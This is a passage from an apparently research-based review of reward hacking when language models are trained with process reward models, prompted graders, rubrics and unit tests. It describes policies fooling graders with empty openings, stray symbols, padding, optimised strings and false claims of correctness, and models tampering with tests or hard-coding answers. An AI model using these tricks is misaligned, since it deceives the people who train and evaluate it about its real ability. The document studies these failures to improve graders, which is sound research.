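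The two studies' results for Qwen's PRM seem to conflict because the researchers combined step scores differently. Extra words hardly changed the scores in the study by Tiwari and colleagues, who used the lowest step score. A new step cannot raise that score unless it also changes the scores of other steps. Restatements raised nearly half of the scores in the study by Shihab and colleagues, who used the average. The weakness therefore comes partly from how developers combine the scores. The 10% threshold is also relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.056 counts.

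Shihab and colleagues tried three simple ways to detect edited solutions. The best one took the lower of the PRM's score and a general language model's score. It caught 34% of the reordered solutions and 19% of the padded ones, and wrongly flagged 5 to 6% of unedited solutions.

### Searching for text that raises the score

Edits made in advance may miss a PRM's worst weaknesses, so Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They guided the search with the PRM's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score.

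A 100-token string raised the average score given by the smallest PRM, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the average for solutions to problems not used in the search from 0.31 to 0.92. The strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore".

The larger PRMs resisted the search much better. At best, it raised Skywork-7B's score from 0.29 to 0.35, and it lowered the score from Qwen's PRM from 0.66 to 0.44. But each search used only eight solutions and tested the string on eight more, so the small differences mean little. In ordinary training, the policy also has no access to the PRM's gradients and must find high-scoring text by trial and error.

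### Training on the score alone

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math contest. The PRM's score was the only reward.

With Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in the 2024 contest. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

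Qwen's PRM best resisted the search for strings, but it was also the PRM that the policy exploited fastest. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The sentence contains no mistake, so a high score for correctness is reasonable. The problem is using that score as the whole reward, as with the empty replies in PURE. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would avoid this problem, because announcing a solution does not make a hard problem easier to solve.

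Skywork-1.5B does try to estimate that chance, so Tiwari and colleagues examined what had raised its scores. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the policy before training
- 0.641 for the policy after training
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training had added 0.395 (0.641 − 0.246), and rewording removed 0.169 (0.641 − 0.472). They therefore attribute 43% of the gain (0.169 / 0.395) to style.

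The other 57% survived rewording but does not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of it probably came from wrong content that still scored well. Tiwari and colleagues also do not report rewording the untrained policy's solutions, so the test has no control. In the earlier edits, rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, though the larger Skywork-7B did the scoring. If the smaller PRM behaves similarly, the policy learned to exploit a sensitivity to style that does not show up in ordinary solutions.

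In its ICML 2026 lay summary, *Reward Under Attack* calls current process reward models "fluency detectors". That description fits the Skywork result better than the Qwen one, where the policy earned full marks without making any mathematical claims.

### Whether the failure extends to other training

The experiment's setup made failure likely. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so GRPO had very few correct solutions to reinforce, however well the PRM ranked them. There was also no check of the final answer to remove the incentive for empty replies.

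More capable policies have learned from PRM scores. In *Math-Shepherd*, training on step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. PURE's run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no answer checks also did well before it collapsed. The published average for that run is 49.3, but the five scores that Cheng, Li and colleagues list in a web article average 48.3, the same as the average for training on answer checks alone.

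Adding an outcome reward does not always prevent the problem either. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, video-editing agents received both process and outcome rewards. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The grader was a prompted language model, so this is only indirect evidence about trained PRMs.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly reports that when a PRM had learned from only 10,000 rollouts, the score it gave the agent on validation tasks kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would not share the same errors. All the PRMs' scores rose during training, so the extra ones did not reveal the problem.

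*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar divergence in a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them at once, over a series of rounds. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, using a PRM based on Mistral-7B to score its partly filled text. On MATH, the PRM's score rose steadily while accuracy fell.

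The table gives the final accuracy at three output lengths, with and without the PRM.

| Test and reward | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, without PRM | 33.2% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| MATH, with PRM | 30.8% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K, without PRM | 72.6% | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K, with PRM | 71.7% | 80.9% | 81.5% |

The losses on MATH are modest, at 1.2 to 3.2 points, and the GSM8K results are mixed. Xie and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which would partly hide any late decline. Noise in the reward is another possible cause of the losses besides reward hacking, because the PRM often returned an invalid number for text in an unfamiliar format and those results were replaced with zeros.

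### Labels from sampled completions

PRMs miss errors partly because their training labels are often wrong. *Math-Shepherd* introduced a method that labels each step by sampling completions from that point and checking whether a language model can still reach the right answer.

Suppose a step is wrong, but one completion in ten recovers from it. With eight completions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard label will mark the wrong step as correct more often than not. If the trainers repeated the procedure, the two labels would disagree about half the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) makes a similar criticism of soft labels, which treat the fraction of successes among a few completions as the true chance of success. More completions would reduce the random error in that fraction, but *SCAN* (2025) attributes wrong labels mainly to the limits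 of the model that produces them.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared PRMs trained on three kinds of label. They measured how well each PRM found the first error on ProcessBench, using a score that requires accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions. They also used each PRM to select one of eight answers to each problem in seven other benchmarks.

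| Source of labels | Training solutions | Score for finding errors | Accuracy of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgements | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels was best at finding errors, despite its smaller dataset. On the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, it located the error in 35.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 12.7% for the PRM trained on completions.

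The order reverses for selecting answers, though the differences are small. Taking the most common of the eight answers beat all three, at 66.2%. A selection test can therefore favour a PRM that is poor at finding errors. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a PRM that overlooks the fault gets credit for choosing that solution.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only solutions for which the completion labels and a language model's judgements placed the first error at the same step. A PRM trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the original, was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels and about as good as one trained on all the language model's judgements.

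Cleaner labels would not have stopped the policy that wrote only an opening sentence. Zhang and colleagues had already developed this filter for the Qwen PRMs, and one of those PRMs gave that sentence full marks. PURE's PRM was trained on human labels, and the policies trained with it also ended up writing empty replies.

### What the PRM sees and what it has learned from

Most PRMs score each step using only the text before it, as *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) points out, so later steps cannot reveal an earlier mistake. If a solver chooses a method that seems sensible but leads to a contradiction, the early step keeps its high score. The lowest-score rule can still penalise the solution if the PRM catches the contradiction. *ReARTeR* (2025), a project on reasoning with retrieved documents, reports that its PRMs were less accurate on early steps than on steps near the end.

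PRMs can also learn to associate a style with correctness. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) show in *Causal Reward Adjustment* that a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that requires a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They argue that a PRM can learn to reward features such as common phrases and step length instead of the logic, because those features often accompany high labels in the training data. Their example comes from a search among solutions, before any policy could learn to exploit the PRM.

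Training a policy makes these weaknesses worse because it changes what the policy writes. The PRM's training data usually comes from models' attempts to solve problems, so it contains few one-sentence replies, endless repetitions or elaborate imitations of a proof. The diffusion model is an extreme case, since its PRM was trained on complete steps in order and then used to score text full of gaps.

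Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, try to supply the missing examples. They train one model to write errors that the PRM misses, while training the PRM to detect them. Models guided by the resulting PRM were 3.4 points more accurate than those guided by the strongest earlier PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task. The extra examples can help only with the kinds of error that the error-writing model produces, and a policy in training may produce others.

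### Training a PRM to approve fewer wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace some of the missed errors to imbalanced training data. In the human-labelled data that Lightman and colleagues collected, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A PRM that approves most steps will therefore be right most of the time.

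They tested Qwen's PRM on PRMBench, a set of solutions with labels on every step. It approved 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones. The imbalance in the human-labelled data cannot fully explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues say they built that PRM from other data. That data may or may not be similarly unbalanced.

Wrong approvals do particular damage when a user selects among many solutions. Suppose a fraction *p* of solutions is correct, and the PRM approves every correct solution and a fraction α of the wrong ones. The chance that an approved solution is correct is:

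*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)α)

If *p* is 20% and α is 69%, this is 27%, and generating more solutions cannot raise it. Wrongly rejecting correct solutions merely means that the user must generate more of them. (The 69% is a rate for steps, used here only as an illustration.)

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to compare two possible next steps after the same text, one correct and one wrong. The training loss is:

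loss = −log σ(score of correct step − score of wrong step)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct step's score rises relative to the other step's, so the PRM learns to rank the two steps rather than label each one separately.

One method creates more examples of wrong steps without new human labels by moving a later step of a solution to an earlier point and labeling it wrong there. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, giving the root before simplifying counts as wrong. Training introduces the comparisons in order of difficulty, starting with pairs whose scores are far apart.

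PRISM reduced wrong approvals on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. Training with the usual loss and the added examples reduced them only to 67.0%, so the comparisons seem to matter. But wrong rejections rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The added examples may contribute, since they teach the PRM to penalise a valid step that comes early, and a capable policy may reasonably skip routine algebra.

Wrong rejections also matter more in training than in selection. Under GRPO, a correct solution that the grader wrongly scores low can get a negative advantage, which makes the model less likely to produce it.

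The improvement did not clearly carry over to ProcessBench. The score for finding the first error rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems, but fell from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using either the original PRM or PRISM as the reward.

| Test | Original PRM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
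| GSM8K | 31.16% | 42.53% |
| MATH-500 | 14.20% | 15.80% |
| AMC | 3.61% | 9.64% |
| Minerva Math | 6.25% | 5.88% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.04% | 4.00% |
| AIME | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PRISM was clearly the better reward on GSM8K, but the results don't include the policy's scores before training, so PRISM may have improved the policy or only damaged it less than the original PRM did. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because an older model of the same size, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, scored 24.9% on MATH before Gao and colleagues applied any reinforcement learning. But that model had already been trained to follow instructions, so the two may not be comparable.

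### Larger and newer PRMs

Newer PRMs find more errors on familiar tests, but they do much worse on harder material. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from three leading models of 2025. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as correct only if it was also properly justified. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but it scored 37.3 on these solutions.

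The PRM's size made little difference. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.5 for finding the first error and beat the larger version at judging every step, 42.4 to 35.5. Pandit and colleagues found that weak graders failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. Some of the drop may reflect the stricter standard, since a PRM that checks for false statements can miss a true statement that lacks a proof.

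A grader that scores higher for accuracy is not necessarily harder to manipulate either. In the tests by Shihab and colleagues, Qwen's PRM scores correlated most strongly with correctness before the edits, but restatements raised a larger share of its scores than of any other model's. Skywork-7B resisted the optimised strings much better than Skywork-1.5B, but Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy against the larger version. They cite earlier work on reward models that score whole responses, in which larger reward models delayed the decline in true performance but did not prevent it.

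## Language models as graders of steps and proofs

A proof problem has no final answer to compare with a known one, and two correct proofs may share few lines. Trainers can ask for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose. Models can also game Lean checks. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the pass rate jumped around update 80 because the model had found loopholes in the checking software.

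Many teams prompt a general language model to grade each proof. This grader needs no step labels, can reconsider an early step after reading a later one, and gives reasons that a person can check. But the policy earns reward for any proof the grader accepts, even if it is wrong.

### From marking scheme to reward

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, describe a full pipeline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a collection of about 5,000 olympiad-style problems:

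1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a 7-point marking scheme for each problem. It lists checkpoints that earn points, errors that earn nothing, and deductions.
2. The policy writes 16 proofs of the same problem.
3. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, reads each proof alongside the scheme and gives it a mark from 0 to 7.
4. GRPO uses the marks as rewards and compares the 16 proofs.

One of their schemes gives 1 point for stating or proving an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded, and 2 for showing that it repeats. If one proof in a group of 16 only states the inequality and the other 15 earn nothing, standard GRPO gives that proof the same advantage a complete proof would get in its place, as with the bonus for code that runs.

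Such groups were probably uncommon here, because Qu and colleagues removed the problems that the starting model never solved. Only 2 to 3% of problems had no successful proof in 16 attempts. Qu and colleagues did not report a run that rewarded only complete proofs, so their results do not show what the partial marks added.

Under GRPO, a grader that is equally generous to every proof of a problem does no harm. To choose a grader, they therefore subtracted each problem's average mark before comparing the candidates' marks with human ones. GPT-OSS-20B was off by an average of 1.56 points with a simple prompt and 1.21 with a prompt that told it to follow the marking scheme strictly. Even the smaller error is larger than the credit for the inequality.

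Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on two sets of proof problems, from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests, and the training prompt came from ProofBench, so some of the ProofBench gain may reflect a better fit to one style of grading. The model's score also rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on problems with checkable answers, which is better evidence of real improvement.

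An experienced evaluator also read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear reward hacking. Gemini sometimes gave slightly higher grades than the evaluator, and their grades differed greatly on one proof, a long calculation with an algebraic error. This check compared the evaluator with Gemini, so it does not show how often the policy got undeserved credit from GPT-OSS-20B during training.

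### Right answers with unsound reasoning

Prompted graders can also help when a problem has a checkable answer, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied such solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on final answers. Their annotators found six kinds of fault in them.

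| Fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Jumping to the right result after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
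| Irrelevant error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Many of the miracle steps may come from memorized answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where they had other faults. A reward for correct answers reinforces recalling the answer as strongly as deriving it soundly.

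To reward the reasoning instead, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem that targets these faults. Gemini then used the rubrics to score sample solutions from 0 to 10, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce those scores. The grader's score replaced the usual reward for a right answer.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which the policy produced at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 tries rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Counting correct answers regardless of reasoning, the figures are about 58% and 84%. Across the researchers' tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer derivations with more room for harmless slips.

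The size of the gain is uncertain, because Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the grader's training examples and judged the final solutions. A human check found that Gemini was fairly accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model. But a problem counts as soundly solved if Gemini approves just one of 1,024 attempts, so even rare mistakes could inflate both models' results.

The new grader still missed many faults, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound. The policy's responses also grew longer during training. Mang and colleagues argue that this growth was not reward hacking, since longer responses were less likely to be sound. That evidence is ambiguous, because a policy that gained marks by padding bad solutions would produce the same pattern.

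### Checking the grader's criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained the grader as well as the policy. Mathematicians gave each proof a mark of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The grader wrote a criticism and a mark, and its reward was:

1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

With this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof the right mark gets full credit even if the fault it cites does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether each fault exists and justifies the mark, and multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. But the checker also produced these quality scores, so some of the improvement may come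 from the grader learning to write criticisms that the checker scores highly, whether or not they are accurate.

The policy had a different fault. When it wrote a proof and then assessed its own work, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the grader easily found errors. To discourage this, they rewarded honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof's mark + 0.24 × (1 − |self-assigned mark − proof's mark|) × quality of the self-assessment

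The table assumes that an accurate self-assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's mark for the proof | Policy's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula removes the reward for falsely claiming that a worthless proof is correct, but it gives 0.24 for a worthless proof that the policy admits is worthless. Suppose a real attempt is correct with probability *p* and worthless otherwise, and the policy judges its own work correctly with probability *q*. If all its self-assessments get full marks for quality, its average reward is 0.76*p* + 0.24*q*. Deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting it gets a higher reward when *p* is below about 0.32(1 − *q*). A policy that misjudges half its proofs would therefore gain by doing this on any problem it solves less than about 16% of the time.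 The incentive disappears as the self-assessments become accurate, and Shao and colleagues do not report a policy exploiting it.

As the policy improved, its errors also became harder to find. The trainers therefore had the grader criticise each new proof many times and used the second checker to confirm the faults. A proof got the lowest mark that any criticism gave it if enough confirmed criticisms supported that mark, and a mark of 1 if the checks confirmed no fault. These automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts. However, if every criticism misses the same error, the proof is labelled 1 and the next grader is trained to accept the error.

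*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) likewise accepts a proof only if it passes all eight of its grader's checks. If each check has a 40% chance of catching an error, eight independent checks would all miss it only 1.7% of the time. But only 66% of sound proofs would pass all eight if each check wrongly rejected 5% of them. Repeated checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors, so they catch fewer than independent checks would.

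The best evidence for the approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is the marks that human experts gave its final proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. These results came from a long search that could check each proof 64 times, and they do not show how much each part of the training contributed.

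### Empty answers that graders accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct, even though comparing a response with a known answer is easier than marking a proof.

They then tested ten empty responses, such as a colon or a blank space, on a range of graders. The table shows how often each grader accepted them.

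| Grader | Average on MATH | Average on five test sets | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 87.7% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.7% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To build their repaired grader, Master-RM-7B, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to the first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The grader still agreed closely with human judgements on normal responses. The fix targets empty openings, though, and they note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as remarks about checking the work, might also fool graders.

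Changing the prompt was less reliable. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a general reasoning set. This fix could not be used for grading proofs, because the grader needs the statement being proved.

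Some newer graders have the same weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepts a lone "{" as the answer to 84.7% of problems, though it rejects almost every other trick they tried. Qwen3.8-27B accepts each trick at most 1.5% of the time.

A loophole matters in training only if the policy sometimes writes the text that triggers it. They therefore predicted which trick would take over from its "exposure":

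exposure = responses per update × share that use the trick × share of those that the grader accepts

A trick's exposure is the number of times it is expected to succeed per update. With 256 responses per update, a trick that appears in 1% of them and succeeds 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2. Lyu and colleagues planted 14 tricks in the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates and then trained it with GRPO. In all 12 main runs where the policy began exploiting a trick, it started with the one that had the highest exposure. It started with the one that had the highest grader acceptance rate in only six.

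Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Most real attempts at these receive no reward, so an accepted trick got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy problems. Blocking a trick by rule gave little protection. In two runs with the previously dominant trick blocked, another trick replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 updates later.

Training does not always collapse. Before the tricks were planted, only 19 of 174,760 responses used any of them, and three runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 updates. But a policy can also learn a trick that nobody planted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy got undeserved credit from a 1.5-billion-parameter grader by filling its answers with brackets and HTML tags. Penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point and using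 a method that keeps training gradients small each limited the problem.

### Tracking the grader during training

To see whether a policy is fooling its grader, trainers need a measure more reliable than the grader's scores during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on math problems with known answers, which they hid from the grader, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the grader's verdicts became less closely related to the truth.

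They then trained the same model to also act as a critic, which earns reward when the grader rejects the solution. With the critic, the grader's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the known answers. The runs with the critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions. This slower training may explain some of the delay in hacking, but it doesn't explain the higher peak as easily.

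The critic could fool the grader too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

For rubrics, the clearest measurements over time come from medicine and science. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the training grader with three stronger models every 25 updates. Among the rubric items for which a response had newly gained credit, it counted those that all three stronger models rejected.

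With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The most common error, about a third of the total, was giving full credit when a response met only some of an item's requirements. A proof grader could make the same mistake with a checkpoint that requires both a bound and a justification.

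A better grader cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the grader during training, strong models rated the trained policy's answers higher with the rubric and the untrained policy's answers higher without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal for clinical advice and attributes it to adding up rubric items, which lets an answer offset a serious fault by covering more points. The marking schemes in *QED-Nano* partly avoid this because they can cap the mark or give no credit when an answer contains certain errors.

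Policies also gain rubric credit by claiming to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) tested for this by having a grader mark responses that did this again and quote supporting text for each item it credited. A quotation shows that the response contains the relevant text, but that text may still be wrong. For one of the project's policies, in 41.2% of groups all eight responses got full rubric credit, so the rubric gave no signal in those groups.

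*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric items during training, so the policy cannot rely on a fixed list. It also compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader every 20 updates. A widening gap is more informative than a gap at a single point, because one grader may always give higher scores than the other.

The proof-writing projects provide weaker evidence of this kind. Qu et al. and Shao et al. had human experts judge proofs from the finished models, which shows how good those proofs were but not whether the grader became less reliable during training.

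### A near-miss worth 0.6

A small experiment shows how patches to a partial-credit scheme can create new problems. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. It asks for the number of pairs of integers *x* and *y* between −100 and 100 that satisfy:

12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0

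The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the right answer is 117.

A 32-billion-parameter grader looked for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate pair. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, or 0.6 in total. Later ones were worth more to keep the policy from stopping at the early steps. An answer of 117 earned 1 and an answer of 118 earned 0.6, whatever the reasoning. A response lost 0.3 if it repeated itself without reaching 117, and 0.5 if it did not put its answer in a box. The reward could not fall below zero.

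| Response, with a boxed answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 117, with or without reasoning | 1.00 |
| 118, with or without reasoning | 0.60 |
| First four milestones, then a different wrong answer | 0.35 |
| 118, with repeated steps | 0.30 |
| First three milestones, a different wrong answer and repeated steps | 0 |

The credit for 118 is meant for a solution whose only mistake is forgetting the duplicate pair. Such a solution reaches four milestones, worth 0.35, so the rule adds 0.25 for writing 118. A bare guess of 118 also earns more than a solution that reaches the same four milestones and then miscounts.

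Clay and colleagues added the penalty for repetition because policies often repeat early steps that earn credit. But each milestone in their scheme counts only once, so repetition earns nothing extra unless it makes the grader more likely to credit a milestone. The penalty also has no effect on a response that already earns zero or reaches 117.

Partial credit did help the ordinary model. It solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with a binary reward, and 92.2% after training with this scheme. The test used the training problem, so it shows that the scheme helped the model find and repeat one answer, not that the model became better at mathematics.

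They also trained a version of the model that they had first taught to avoid the right answer, 117. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave that answer. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, but it could equally have learned to write 118, which earns exactly 0.6 without any steps. If every response in a group did so, training on that group would not push the model towards 117.

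### Prompted graders compared with PRMs

| | PRM | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Labels for many steps | A prompt, and often a rubric for each problem |
| Work per solution | Usually one reading | A reading and a written assessment, sometimes repeated |
| What it can assess | Usually each step, given the text before it | The whole argument, including gaps and later contradictions |
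| Known exploits | Needless steps, restatements and one-sentence replies | Stray symbols, empty openings, claims of correctness and partly met criteria |

How much compute grading takes depends on how the trainer uses the language model. Mang and colleagues called Gemini once per problem to write a rubric, and they estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would have taken about 200 calls. But a grader must still read every solution during training. In *QED-Nano*, the grader read 1,024 proofs per update, so speed was one reason for choosing a small one.

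Rubrics also improved coverage in a direct test. Mang and colleagues compared three ways of spotting right answers with unsound reasoning, using an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Their rubric grader scored 0.693, a model prompted with only a list of common faults scored 0.549, and a PRM scored 0.381. The rubric may not explain the whole gain, because their grader had also learned from Gemini's scores.

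Both kinds of grader can be fooled by a response that promises a solution but doesn't give one. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against Qwen's PRM ended up saying that it would solve the problem step by step and then stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that almost the same sentence fooled Qwen2.5-72B on 86.1% of MATH problems, even though that grader had been given the correct answer.

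## Gaming the final test or answer check

A stray symbol or a confident opening can fool a language model that grades solutions, but it won't make a broken program pass its unit tests. Models game unit tests and answer checks in other ways, even when only a complete pass earns reward. An exploit that appears in training with partial credit may therefore not be caused by the partial credit.

A model can game the final check by hard-coding the answers, which it may know from the problem statement, a file it can open or its earlier training. If it can edit the test files, it can also change the expected answers, delete a failing test or interfere with the software that counts failures. Such tampering can pass all the tests at once, without a hard-coded answer for each.

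A wrong program can also pass because the tests are weak, for instance when an honest attempt misses a case that the test-writer also missed.

In mathematics, usually only the final answer is checked, so a model can pass by guessing or by recalling the answer. Mang and colleagues suspected recall in many solutions with unsound reasoning. On a question with five options, a random guess earns 0.2 on average, which is more than the model earns by trying to solve the problem if it succeeds less than 20% of the time. The verifier that checks the answer can also make mistakes. If it accepts any response that contains the right number, a model can pass by listing many numbers. In one of the PURE runs, the verifier began to accept long, repetitive responses just before training collapsed.

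### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a report on an early system for programming contests, estimates how many of the programs that passed the tests in the CodeContests collection were wrong. With the original tests, the figure was 62%. AlphaCode's developers cut it to 4% by adding tests made from altered versions of existing inputs and by filtering the collection.

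That 4% does not count programs that give right answers too slowly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests are of this kind, and that 60% of those that pass the tests in APPS, another collection, are wrong.

Slow programs pass the tests because random inputs are rarely the worst case. One of their example problems is to compute the sum of the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately. On a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short, so the program needs roughly a million steps. If the nodes form a single chain, it needs about 5 billion.

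To catch more of these programs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write code that generates test inputs, including some meant to break particular flawed solutions. If a problem's answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", a separate generator produces inputs for each category, which also reduces the reward for always giving the same answer. The expected outputs came from human-written solutions.

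They then compared the tests' verdicts with those of the contest sites. The table shows the share of programs passing the tests that were actually correct, for problems in the top four of seven difficulty levels.

| Who wrote the programs | CodeContests tests | TACO tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.8% | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.1% | 34.1% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 63.3% | 82.4% |
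| Human programmers | 56.8% | 62.2% | 64.2% |

(The human programmers worked on a different sample of problems.)

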